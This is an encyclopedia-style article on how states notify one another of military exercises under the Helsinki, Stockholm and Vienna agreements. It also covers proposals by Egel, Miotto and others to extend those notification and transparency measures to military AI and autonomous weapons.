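# Proposals to notify exercises and deployments of military AI and autonomous systems

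## How states notify one another of military activity

Governments often tell one another about military activity before it happens. A state planning a large exercise near a border may write to its neighbours weeks ahead with the dates, the place and the number of troops, so that they do not mistake it for the start of an invasion. European states have done this under written agreements since 1975. Since about 2020, researchers, UN bodies and some governments have proposed similar arrangements for military artificial intelligence (AI) and for weapons and vehicles that operate with little or no human control.

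Such a notice is a confidence-building measure (CBM), a usually voluntary step that states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of unintended war. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, calls these steps "confidence- and security-building measures".

### Kinds of measure

The proposals for AI draw on several kinds of measure, often in a single list. Advance notification is a message to other states before an exercise, movement or deployment begins, such as a letter about a border exercise. Incident notification follows an accident, a malfunction or a dangerous encounter. If Soviet and American warships collided in the 1970s, for instance, each navy had to give the other information about it.

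Information exchange is the regular sharing of facts such as holdings, doctrine, budgets or procurement plans, and is not tied to any one event. The yearly reports that OSCE states make on their armed forces are the best-known example. Observation means inviting foreign representatives to watch an exercise or a demonstration of a new weapon.

A constraint measure limits the size, frequency or place of military activity, whereas the other measures let a state do as it likes provided it tells other states. One constraint, which European states agreed in 1986, barred any state from holding an exercise of more than 75,000 troops unless it had announced the plan over a year ahead.

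### From Helsinki to Vienna

The European practice began with the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a series of East–West talks that later became the OSCE. Its members wanted to reduce the danger of misjudging military activity where states "lack clear and timely information about the nature of such activities". They agreed to notify one another of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days before the start. The notice had to give the general purpose, the states involved, the type and number of forces, the area and the expected dates.

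The commitment was modest, and the text describes it as voluntary. States could decide whether to invite observers and whom to invite. A country whose territory extended beyond Europe, such as the Soviet Union, needed to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. Governments still used the system. In January 1976, the British minister Roy Hattersley told Parliament that Britain and its NATO allies had already notified seven exercises, including all those with more than 25,000 troops (Hansard, 1976).

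Eleven years later, the same 35 states agreed to stricter rules. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) doubled the notice period to 42 days and cut the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. Hosts had to invite observers from every other participating state to exercises above a set size. Each November, governments also had to exchange calendars of the notifiable exercises they planned for the following year.

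The largest change was inspection. A state that doubted another's compliance could ask to send a team of up to four people, and the other state had to agree. It had to reply within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours of the request. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Inspectors could survey the area from the ground and the air and count the tanks there, but they had no right of access to military vehicles, aircraft or ships. This limit matters for anyone who hopes to check a notice about the software inside them.

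The first Vienna Document, adopted in 1990, kept the Stockholm rules and added a yearly exchange of information about forces and budgets. States revised it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. The 2011 revision, which is still the current version, came after what the OSCE article *Vienna Document 2011* calls an 11-year deadlock. Like the Stockholm text, it is a politically binding agreement, not a treaty. Governments promise to observe it but have no legal duty to do so.

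| | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 | Vienna 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before an exercise | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Trigger for land forces | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Observers | At the host's choice | Host must invite all states above a set size | Host must invite all states above a set size |
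| Inspection on demand | None | Up to three a year in each state | Up to three a year in each state |

### One notification, step by step

Suppose an OSCE state plans an exercise on its own territory, starting on 1 June, with 14,000 troops from three brigades. Under the Vienna Document 2011, states must give notice of a land exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops, including support troops, or 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles, or 250 artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 millimetres or more. This applies only if the force forms a division or at least two brigades or regiments under one operational command. With 14,000 troops in three brigades, this exercise qualifies. For an amphibious landing or a parachute assault, the threshold is 3,000 troops.

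The state on whose territory the exercise takes place must list it in its annual calendar by 15 November of the year before, so other states should already know roughly what is coming. It must then send formal written notice to all the other participating states at least 42 days ahead, so by 20 April, even if every soldier taking part is foreign.

The notice follows a fixed form, which the Vienna Document adopted from the Stockholm Document with small changes. It first gives the exercise's name, general purpose, participating states, level of command and dates. It then lists how many troops each state is sending and the number of divisions or brigades, tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters by category. The host also gives the coordinates of the exercise area and describes each phase and its tactical purpose, from the first troop transfers to the troops' return. Air activity does not require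 notice by itself, but the host includes it in the notice for a land exercise if it expects 200 or more sorties (individual flights), not counting helicopter flights.

Observation has a higher threshold than notification. Under the 2011 text, a host must invite observers once an exercise reaches 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, so this exercise is open to them. The host sends the invitation with the notice. Each state has 21 days to reply and may send up to two observers, military or civilian. The host briefs them on the scenario, gives them a map and a daily programme, drives them around the area and lets them meet commanders and see the main combat units, but it may keep them out of restricted sites. Under the CSCE text of 1986, observers are there to confirm that the activity "is non-threatening in character" and matches the notice.

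The 42-day notice requirement has a large exception for exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops. The host need only notify other states when the troops start moving, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. Armies have good reasons to test readiness this way, but the exception removes advance notice of the sudden troop gatherings that alarm neighbours.

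The Document has a separate procedure for activity that no state has notified. A state worried by unusual troop movements may ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to answer. If the answer does not satisfy the first state, it may call a meeting within another 48 hours. In *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, Raynova (2016) compares this procedure with the rules of other agreements and points out that it works only after the fact. Under the Document, states also agree to name a contact point for hazardous military incidents and to report such incidents quickly.

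In February 2022 the Baltic states used these procedures to ask about a Russian exercise in Belarus. Russia's ambassador replied that it fell below the threshold, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Russian forces invaded Ukraine that month, some of them from Belarus. Any system of thresholds has the same weakness, because a state can claim that its activity falls below the threshold, and if inspectors cannot visit, its neighbours can check the claim only against their own intelligence.

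### The Vienna Document's present condition

The Document was in difficulty well before 2022. States normally update it every five years, but the German Federal Foreign Office reports that this has been impossible since 2016 and blames Russia. Germany and other states proposed a package of changes in 2019, without success. Russian negotiators preferred to implement the 2011 text unchanged, along with some later decisions. The existing measures were still useful. By October 2014, in the first year of fighting in eastern Ukraine, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits there, though the teams could not enter areas the Ukrainian government did not control.

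Russia then withdrew its cooperation in stages. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) recounts that it suspended visits to verify its data in early January 2022. A year later it stopped supplying the data. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) dates that decision to 16 January 2023, when Konstantin Gavrilov, head of the Russian delegation at the Vienna talks on military security, wrote about it to the chair of the OSCE's security forum. Gavrilov publicly confirmed the decision on 6 March.

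Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023) quotes the two reasons given in Gavrilov's letter: the Czech Republic had suspended its own commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine had refused to take part in the 2023 exchange. Later that March, Nikolay Kobrinets, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, also told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Ukraine's military might use the information. The timing weakens the complaint about others' defaults, because the Czech suspension in July 2022 and Ukraine's announcement that November both came after Russia had invaded and had stopped allowing verification. The worry about military use is more credible, since a list of units and their locations, which reassures neighbours in peacetime, helps an enemy choose targets in war. Ukraine had at least as much reason to worry about this as Russia did.

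Russia reportedly did not renounce the Document, so it remains a participant but does not meet its obligations. The other states can still notify one another, but most are allies or partners with little to fear from one another's exercises. Graef (2025), writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, wants the OSCE to reassess its notification and observation requirements in light of the war, and counts uncrewed aircraft and long-range precision strikes among the new problems. Adding AI to the Vienna Document would extend an agreement that its most heavily armed European member has stopped carrying out.

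### Encounters at sea and transfers of arms

Two other arrangements recur in the proposals. One is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which grew out of a series of close calls in the late 1960s, when American and Soviet ships bumped one another and aircraft of both countries made threatening passes. The United States suggested talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group on security and science, the US Navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the 1972 Moscow summit after two rounds of talks.

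Most of the agreement is a code of conduct for warships and aircraft that meet on or over the high seas. Crews must keep clear enough to avoid collision and stay out of the other side's formations. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine lights onto those ships' bridges. A ship that shadows another must keep a safe distance, and ships use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. These rules do not require a navy to announce an exercise as such, but the agreement does call for each side to warn mariners by radio broadcast, as a rule three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft in flight.

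After a collision or other incident, the two navies exchange information through naval attachés, officers posted to their countries' embassies in each other's capitals. They also meet every year to review how the agreement is working. These meetings continued after the Cold War, and the US Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records one on 25 May 2021. Other pairs of countries have copied the model, and Raynova counted eleven such agreements by 2016.

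In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was an interested party, and relations between the two countries had changed in other ways too. Still, the agreement had a practical advantage over the Vienna Document, because two navies ran it between themselves and it covered a narrow subject on which both risked losing crews.

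The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly set up in 1991, is an information exchange open to every UN member. Each year governments report the major weapons they exported or imported in the previous calendar year, in seven categories from battle tanks to missiles. They may also report their own holdings and purchases from domestic industry. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 175 states that have reported at least once and estimates that the Register captures about 90 percent of the volume of the world arms trade. The second figure is a better measure of the Register's reach, because the first includes even a state that reported only once, in the 1990s.

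The Register already covers armed drones. In 2016 a group of government experts recommended renaming the category for combat aircraft to include armed uncrewed ones, according to a United Nations report from that year. The UNODA list of categories now includes uncrewed versions of both combat aircraft and attack helicopters. But governments sort their entries by type of aircraft, so an armed drone that a pilot steers from the ground would go in the same column as one that finds its own targets.

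### Degrees of autonomy, and what a rival might misread

The difference between uncrewed and autonomous systems matters to all the proposals. An uncrewed system is a vehicle, ship or aircraft with nobody aboard, whoever or whatever controls it. If it is remotely piloted, a person elsewhere steers it and decides when to fire. A partly autonomous system may follow a route, avoid obstacles and pick out possible targets on its own, then wait for an operator to approve an attack. A fully autonomous system finds and attacks targets with no further human decision once a person has switched it on and set its limits. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive on a target, can work this way against radar transmitters.

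These are points on a scale, and one machine can move between them. A drone may fly under remote control until jamming cuts the radio link, then continue without an operator. Governments and researchers define "autonomous weapon system" differently. Broad definitions include any weapon that performs some or all of its functions, such as finding or engaging targets, without an operator's intervention. Narrower ones include only weapons that both select and attack targets by themselves.

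AI for decision support is software that helps people decide, for example by sorting through satellite images, ranking possible targets or suggesting where to send troops. It need not be part of any weapon. An officer may act on its advice with a crewed aircraft or an ordinary howitzer, and an outside observer could not tell that software was involved.

The proposals respond to the worry that a rival may misread what an autonomous system is doing, or why it was sent. For example, an uncrewed boat might turn sharply towards a foreign destroyer because a remote operator ordered it to, because its software was steering around a fishing net, or because its steering had failed. The destroyer's captain would have perhaps a minute to decide which, with no crew on the boat to hail or observe. If the captain opened fire, the boat's owner might not know what the boat had done to provoke it.

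The decision to send the boat is also hard to interpret. Governments usually think carefully before they put sailors in danger, so a rival can learn something about how much a government is prepared to risk when it sends a crewed ship into disputed water. An uncrewed vessel puts none of its owner's sailors in danger, so the rival has less to go on in guessing whether it is a probe, a routine patrol or the opening of an attack.

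Advance notice might settle some of these questions, but the existing rules would rarely require it. The Vienna Document's thresholds are based on numbers of soldiers, tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery. An exercise with a thousand armed drones and five hundred people to run them would reach none of these thresholds.

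## Two proposals to extend the Vienna Document to autonomous and AI-equipped weapons

The two most detailed proposals for extending the Vienna Document to autonomous and AI-equipped weapons leave its rules on announcing exercises unchanged. Neither adds drones to the thresholds for exercises, which would be the simplest way to bring a thousand armed drones under the Document. Egel (2021), in *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments*, wants governments to tell one another which partly autonomous weapons they have and how people control them. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, wants them to share their plans for military AI, report accidents and display new equipment.

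### Egel's four measures

Naomi Egel was a doctoral candidate in political science at Cornell University when she wrote her essay, which won second prize in a competition that the OSCE ran with a peace research institute in Hamburg. She accepts that autonomous weapons can malfunction, but thinks the greater risk is how other states interpret and react to their use. Speed adds to the risk, because operators have little time to correct a weapon that reacts faster than they do. Software that keeps learning without supervision also adds to it, because users do not choose what it learns, and a rival who sees the weapon do something alarming cannot easily tell whether a commander ordered it.

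Egel's broad definition of an autonomous weapon includes air defence systems, armed drones and the protection systems with which armoured vehicles shoot down incoming rockets. Her proposal, however, is limited to partly autonomous weapons, in which a person can still intervene. Diplomats in Geneva were already discussing fully autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and Egel did not want the OSCE to compete with those talks. She also thought that the talks' focus on full autonomy left out most of the weapons already in service. But under her proposal, a government could withhold information about the weapons its neighbours would most like to know about, on the ground that they belong to the Geneva talks.

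Egel starts by proposing a register in which each state would list its partly autonomous weapons, such as types of armed drone or sentry gun. OSCE states already tell one another in their yearly reports when they deploy new types or versions of major weapons, and how many. The reports do not separate autonomous weapons from manually operated ones, so a neighbour who reads that an army has sixty new armoured vehicles cannot tell what they can do without a driver. To show how many types a register might list, she cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 381 types of autonomous weapon in public sources alone.

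Governments would first have to agree on what to list. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence*, compares the positions of France, Russia and the United Kingdom and finds that all three want to keep weapons under human control but mean different things by autonomy. France separated "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons. The British government described an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which hardly any weapon of the time could do. One army might therefore list an air defence gun that another army with the same gun leaves out. Egel offers a workable definition, but the register would depend on 57 states agreeing on it or another one.

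Under the second measure, states would exchange information on whether each weapon navigates, selects targets or decides to fire without an operator, and on how a person can step in. The usual terms are "human in the loop", for an operator who must approve an action before the weapon takes it, and "human on the loop", for one who watches and can override it. The difference is large for a pilot whose aircraft drifts towards a foreign air defence battery, because a battery with a human on the loop fires unless the operator stops it.

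This exchange is the newest part of Egel's proposal, and she points to no existing provision of the Vienna Document for it. She justifies it by noting that several governments say humans will always remain in ultimate control without explaining what this means in practice. Answers to her questions would be more informative than that assurance, but they would go out of date easily, since a crew may be able to switch the same battery from one mode to the other.

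Her third proposal, on doctrine, has a firmer basis because states already exchange information on their defence policies, including military doctrine, under the Vienna Document. The text does not specify which elements of doctrine to cover or in how much detail. Egel would have states describe their rules for using autonomous weapons, rather than the software that runs them. An army might, for example, allow a system to select buildings as targets but not individual people, or confine it to certain areas. If a government had told its neighbours that its armed drones never select targets near a border, and one then did, the neighbours could ask about that specific breach of the stated rules, and the government would have a reason to explain it quickly.

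Finally, Egel proposes visits at which foreign representatives watch training with autonomous weapons or see operators demonstrate how they intervene. These would build on the Vienna Document's existing provisions for visiting bases and observing military activities, in which she finds no particular gap. She argues that OSCE states have made such visits routine, whereas governments elsewhere often resist them, and that visits would give others more reason to believe the written reports. Observers could see an operator halt a simulated attack, but they would have to trust that crews work the same way in war.

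The essay contains no deadlines, thresholds or standard form, and it would not require states to announce exercises or deployments. Other states would learn of upcoming training with autonomous weapons only if the host chose to invite them.

### An addendum or a separate document

Egel leaves open whether governments would attach these measures to the Vienna Document as an addendum or adopt them as a separate set. She calls an addendum "a logical progression that would be acceptable to states". That was optimistic even in January 2021, because Russia had blocked any update of the Document since 2016, according to the German foreign ministry. She suggests negotiating the measures in the Structured Dialogue, a series of OSCE talks that began in 2016, or in a new body.

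The model for a separate document is a set of sixteen voluntary measures on cyber security that OSCE states adopted between 2013 and 2016. Under these measures, governments share information on their cyber doctrines, strategies and policies, and may report vulnerabilities in computer systems. Egel is encouraged that the United States and Russia agreed to them while relations between the two were tense, and Miotto calls them an "existing successful model". The states did succeed in negotiating the measures, but neither Egel nor Miotto gives a case in which the exchanges prevented a misunderstanding, and all sixteen measures date from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

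The research on cyber measures that Miotto reviews is a better guide to what rivals might accept. It suggests that even unfriendly states may exchange information on doctrine and how they organise their cyber forces, but are unlikely to let one another observe cyber exercises because they want to keep their capabilities secret. Like-minded states are more open to announcing such exercises and inviting observers. If the same holds for autonomous weapons, states are more likely to accept Egel's proposed exchange on doctrine than her proposed visits, at least where reassurance is most needed.

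Cyber security has remained on the OSCE's programme. In September 2026 Switzerland, which chaired the organisation that year, held a conference in Zug on keeping cyber incidents from growing into international crises (OSCE, 2026).

Egel hopes other regional organisations will use any OSCE measures on autonomous weapons as a template, as they have used its cyber measures. OSCE members include seven of the ten largest arms producers of 2015–2019, but not China, which she describes as a leader in autonomous weapons. She sees an OSCE text as groundwork for a global agreement that would include China. She cites the OSCE's work on small arms, which began with a set of principles in 1993 and in her view helped to prepare the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. Military software could change a great deal over a similar twenty-year period.

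### Why Miotto prefers hardware to software

Nicolò Miotto works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre but wrote in a personal capacity. Because of the war in Ukraine, he does not expect governments to amend the Vienna Document soon. He suggests that states, including those outside the OSCE, borrow from it for voluntary measures on military AI. His scope follows the Document's list of weapons, so it includes AI in equipment such as tanks, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft but excludes warships, uncrewed boats and nuclear command systems.

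Researchers and companies have recommended many measures for AI, which Miotto sorts into two groups. The first deals with the software itself, through measures such as system cards, in which developers describe what an AI model is for and where it fails. The second deals with suspicion between states, through hotlines, joint declarations, crisis simulations or agreements to share information about incidents.

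He thinks measures on software will fail for two reasons. First, an army that discloses where its AI performs badly also shows an enemy where to attack, so governments will usually put military strength before openness. Second, researchers are unsure how to test whether a military AI system will behave as its designers intended, so inspectors might not be able to tell even if a government gave them full access to the code.

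Miotto therefore turns to the machines and why states deploy them. In his hypothetical example, a state uses a drone with AI navigation to gather intelligence along its border. He argues that the state's neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there and whether it signals a change in military posture. The European Leadership Network's *From crisis to strategy* takes a similar view of transparency in general: in times of confrontation, it serves mainly to build confidence about peaceful intentions and military capacities.

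This is a sensible way around military secrecy, but hardware and software are harder to separate than they seem. Two drones of the same model can behave very differently if only one needs an operator's approval to attack. Egel's questions about human control address this difference. A state could answer them without handing over any code, so it could disclose more than a description of the aircraft without publishing a system card.

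### Plans and budgets

Miotto first uses Chapter II of the Document, on defence planning. Under it, states describe their medium- and long-term intentions for the size, structure, training and equipment of their forces, along with their policy, doctrine and budgets. They also report training programmes, major purchases and any estimates they have of research and development spending. Miotto would like governments to voluntarily add what they spend on military AI, which AI-equipped weapons they are developing or buying, and any new doctrine for using them.

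Any state may ask another to clarify what it has reported. Miotto recommends discussing AI at the High-Level Military Doctrine Seminar, an occasional OSCE meeting where chiefs of defence, diplomats and academics discuss changes in doctrine and their effect on armed forces. A general could ask the officer responsible there why a neighbouring state had moved reconnaissance from crewed aircraft to autonomous drones.

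This is the measure of his most similar to Egel's, since both would add doctrine on autonomous systems to an existing exchange. It would help a government judge where a rival's forces are heading over several years, but would reveal little about what a particular drone was doing on a given night. It also relies on the kind of military data that Russia stopped supplying in 2023.

### A drone that strays over a border

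Chapter III of the Document, on risk reduction, has a procedure for hazardous military incidents. Miotto applies it to a drone that accidentally enters a hostile neighbour's airspace because its AI navigation fails. The neighbour might mistake this for a deliberate intrusion.

Under the procedure, the drone's owner could call the neighbour's contact point, say that the navigation system has failed, and give technical and political details to help show that nobody ordered the flight. If no call came, the neighbour could ask for an explanation. Governments could later discuss the incident at the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body in Vienna that deals with military matters, or at their annual meeting on implementing the Document.

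Miotto also wants a shared record of such incidents. Each entry would give the location, the type of weapon or equipment and what went wrong, such as a breach of airspace or a mistaken target. States could send the entries over the OSCE Communications Network, which they already use to exchange Vienna Document information. Over time, the record might show whether a certain kind of failure was common, which would make later claims of malfunction easier to judge.

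This is the most practical item in either proposal. The procedure applies to military incidents in general, so governments can use it for an incident involving AI without an amendment. Egel starts from the same fear of misreading but proposes no equivalent. She says only that her measures would not remove the risk of malfunctions.

An air defence crew may still have to decide about the drone before anyone reaches the contact point. The neighbouring government may also doubt the explanation, because a government that sent the drone on purpose would blame the software too. Narayan, in *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*, a British statement to the OSCE, accuses Russia of a pattern of "reassurance without transparency" and of refusing to engage with the organisation's risk-reduction procedures before the invasion. After that experience, many European governments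 would want more than a telephone call before they accepted a Russian account of a stray drone.

### An armoured vehicle on show

Chapter IV, on contacts, requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon or equipment to arrange a demonstration for all the other participating states. Miotto proposes to apply this rule to AI-equipped weapons. In his example, an army shows an armoured vehicle that plans its own path and adjusts it as it drives. Officers explain what the new vehicle can do that the previous version could not. They need not reveal the algorithm, its training data or other technical details. The visitors could then bring up the demonstration at the Forum or the annual meeting.

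He thinks governments might agree to this because they like to show off their advances to rivals, and a demonstration lets them do so while keeping their technological lead. That makes the measure easier to adopt, but a display designed to impress rivals will not necessarily reassure them. The host chooses the course and the weather, and a vehicle that steers itself well round a test track may still drive into a ditch or across a border in fog.

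The rule's trigger is also a problem, because it applies when a state deploys a new type of equipment, and armies can add AI to vehicles they have owned for years. A tank with new navigation software is arguably still the same tank, and the state that owns it might see no need to invite anyone. Miotto refers to "new types" of AI-equipped weapons but does not settle whether a software upgrade creates a new type. Governments would have to agree that it sometimes does for the measure to cover much of what armies are doing with AI.

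Miotto wants foreign officers at demonstrations, but he does not want to extend Chapter VI, under which states invite observers to large exercises. He expects governments to find an extension "particularly sensitive and intrusive". He says little more on the point, but at a demonstration the host decides what the vehicle does, whereas observers at an exercise watch a whole unit use it alongside other forces over several days, and may see how often it fails or how far the soldiers trust it. The distinction can matter only for exercises below the existing thresholds, because above them hosts must already admit observers, who will see any AI-equipped vehicles that take part unless the host keeps them out of sight.

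### No advance notice in either proposal

None of Miotto's seven recommendations concerns advance notification of exercises or deployments. He lists notification of exercises among the standard confidence-building measures and mentions that like-minded states are open to it for cyber exercises, but does not extend the idea to AI. His closest proposal is the exchange on defence planning, which includes training programmes for the coming years.

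| | Egel | Miotto |
|---|---|---|
| Standing list of weapons | Register of partly autonomous weapons | Details of AI-equipped weapons in defence plans |
| Human control | Which functions are autonomous and how people intervene | No separate measure |
| Doctrine | Rules and limits on use | New doctrines that involve AI |
| Budgets and research | No measure | Voluntary estimates |
| Incident notification | No measure | Contact points, later discussion and a shared record |
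| Demonstrations | Operators show how they intervene | Armies show new equipment without its software |
| Observation of training or exercises | Yes | No, as too intrusive |
| Advance notification | No measure | No measure |

The omission is odd given his own example of neighbours who want to know why a state has sent an AI-navigated drone to its border. The state could tell them in a short message before the first flight. They would learn from a defence plan, years earlier, that the state meant to buy such drones, and the incident procedure would help once one had crashed or strayed. Neither measure covers an ordinary patrol that alarms the other side.

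A neighbouring state could try to use Chapter III's procedure for unusual military activity to ask about a sudden concentration of autonomous drones, although it would have to notice them first. Miotto does not discuss this partial remedy.

Two shorter papers published within weeks of the invasion also do not propose advance notice. *Strengthening the OSCE's Role in Strategic Stability* (Favaro 2022) drew on a workshop of experts and officials at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Favaro recommends a voluntary exchange of information, through a modernised Vienna Document, on how autonomous weapons select targets and decide to engage, and whether people can override them. This is close to Egel's exchange on human control. Favaro also recommends more openness about command and control, and extra crisis channels for cases in which new technology could make a confrontation escalate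 quickly. Finally, she suggests a "nutritional label" showing others what an AI-enabled system contains, but does not specify what it would list.

Nadibaidze, who shared first prize in the same competition a year after Egel entered it, considers an exchange of information and observations on AI weapons a realistic first step. The main goal is a political declaration in which OSCE states would commit to human control over the use of force and agree on what the term means. They could put it in the Vienna Document or negotiate it in a new working group. If they succeeded, Egel's register and exchange would be easier to run, because governments would share a definition of human control.

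The four authors disagree about Russia's role, which heavily affects the value of any exchange. Favaro suggests that like-minded states go ahead among themselves until Russia is ready to engage differently. Nadibaidze sees Russia's membership as the OSCE's advantage over NATO and the European Union, and talks on AI as a way to ease tension between Russia and the United States. Miotto is closer to Favaro and sees talks among friendly states as preparation for a better time. An exchange without Russia would let friendly states test a reporting form, but it would do little about the misreading that all four authors fear, because France, for example, is already unlikely to mistake a German drone patrol for an attack.

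### How OSCE governments have responded

OSCE politicians and diplomats took up the subject before most of these papers appeared. In July 2019 the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, adopted a declaration in Luxembourg that, as Nadibaidze quotes, urged participating states "to support international negotiations to ban lethal autonomous weapons". The declaration called for a treaty to be negotiated elsewhere. It did not ask governments to notify one another of anything, and the Assembly cannot bind them.

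Governments discussed new military technology at the Forum for Security Co-operation in September 2020, under a German chair. In the European Union's *EU Statement on new technologies* (2020), the member states named artificial intelligence among several technologies that might change how countries see threats. They supported "a substantial modernisation" of the Vienna Document but did not say what a modernised Document should contain on AI. They saw some benefit in voluntary briefings at the Forum, but added that briefings could not replace mandatory reporting. A week later the Forum held a separate dialogue on implementing and modernising the Document, and *OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation 956th Plenary Meeting. Security Dialogue* (2020) gives the EU's position.

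Armenia chaired the next discussion in May 2021, having fought a war with Azerbaijan the previous autumn in which both sides used drones. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Challenges of new generation warfare discussed at OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation* (2021) describes the discussion's subject as non-nuclear, "contactless" warfare with high-precision weapons, which is much broader than AI. According to Miotto, the formal talks of 2019–2021 included the question of whether states should update the Vienna Document and other arms control agreements for military AI. The talks produced no such update.

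Miotto reports that neither the Forum nor the Assembly had returned to the subject recently. He blames the war for hindering wider arms control talks, though informal discussions continued elsewhere. The last Forum meeting he cites took place nine months before the invasion, so the war probably prolonged a pause that had already begun. The Forum returned to the subject on 26 February 2025, when Spain, then its chair, held a session on the "responsible military use of new and emerging technologies".

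The OSCE's official journal of the session, *1099th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2025), lists statements by nineteen delegations, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye. The Delegation of Armenia (2025) recalled the dialogue it had chaired in 2021 and said that such questions should "remain high on the agenda". It called for human accountability, legal review of weapons and care in exporting them, but did not propose that states notify one another.

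By 2025, the EU had also moved away from notification. The *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025), which eleven other states joined, called for principles on responsible use, human control over decisions to use force, and the exchange of best practices. It based these on the OSCE's Code of Conduct on military and political matters, under which states must guard against accidental or unauthorised use of military means. The EU's 2020 statement had at least linked new technology with a modernised Vienna Document, which the 2025 text does not mention.

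Russia rejected further discussion. In *Responsible military use of new and emerging technologies*, Zhdanova (2025), the acting head of the Russian delegation, told the Forum that the topic had "absolutely no relevance" for it. She argued that the OSCE lacked the expertise and would undermine the UN bodies already working on the topic. She also suspected that some European countries wanted to use the Forum to fix principles before the talks in Geneva. She said that one session was enough and that any attempt to put the topic back on the agenda would have "no chance of gaining consensus".

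The OSCE takes decisions by consensus, so this blocks Egel's addendum and probably a separate document as well. Zhdanova objected to principles of responsible use and did not discuss registers or incident reports. But she insisted that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI weapons under human control, and a government that holds this view has little reason to report its methods to its neighbours.

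Discussion has since continued mostly in conferences, where decisions do not require Russia's consent. The OSCE's *Annotated Agenda* (2025) for a May 2025 meeting with its Asian partner countries included a session on AI-enabled weapons, drones and the risk of miscalculation. It listed "transparency, confidence-building, and responsible innovation" among the remedies to consider. In February 2026, a speaker told members of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (2026) that the use of AI in surveillance, targeting and military decisions challenges sovereignty and democratic control.

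A larger conference followed in Geneva in May 2026, attended by more than 200 people from 50 OSCE states and three partner countries, according to the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship's *Anticipating Technologies* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) lists the main subjects as the geopolitical effects of new technology, water and energy security, and the use of AI for early warning and conflict prevention. The last subject concerns AI as a tool for peacekeeping, which governments can discuss far more easily than their own weapons.

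The United Kingdom was due to take over the Forum's chair in September 2026. In June 2026, the UK government's *OSCE remains vital to tell truths and hold each other to account* (2026) listed the country's priorities as defending OSCE principles, supporting Ukraine, holding Russia to account and promoting "responsible security management", but did not include military AI among them.

Voluntary briefings are the closest remaining option to advance notice. In the UK government's *The importance of dialogue even during crisis*, British diplomats describe briefing the Forum on military exercises above and below the Vienna Document's thresholds. Such a briefing needs no new agreement, and Russia's objection to AI as an agenda item would not obviously prevent one. A government planning an exercise with a thousand armed drones could use a briefing to announce it and explain how far the drones would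 operate by themselves. But it would not have to, and a briefing would give other states no right to send observers.

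## Two proposals modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement

In January 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre raised the possibility of a state telling its neighbours before it sends autonomous weapons into an area, a step that neither Egel nor Miotto proposes. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. They wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies settled how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met.

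Three years later at the same think tank, Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, developed the idea into proposed rules for American and Chinese uncrewed ships and aircraft. His main recommendations cover how these vehicles should behave but don't include advance notice of where they are going.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

A government can order a frigate captain to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and trust the captain to work out what this means when a foreign coastguard ship blocks the way. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre argue that an autonomous vessel will follow its programming even when it no longer fits the situation. Its commanders cannot foresee every encounter, so sending it into a crisis commits them to actions they might not choose at the time. If the vessel loses its radio link, they cannot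 call it back, and it may go on fighting after political leaders have agreed to stop.

Human forces have sometimes done the same. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after a peace treaty had ended the War of 1812, because the news travelled too slowly. With an autonomous system, the other side also has to question whether any person intended the system's actions, a doubt that Egel raised.

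Horowitz and Scharre suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and the sea. It would contain "rules of the road" for autonomous systems that meet another country's forces. It could also provide for information sharing about possible deployments in disputed areas, consultation between the two militaries, and a hotline to deal with incidents as they happen. It would not have to be legally binding or as formal as the 1972 agreement, but states would need to write it down so that each knew what to expect.

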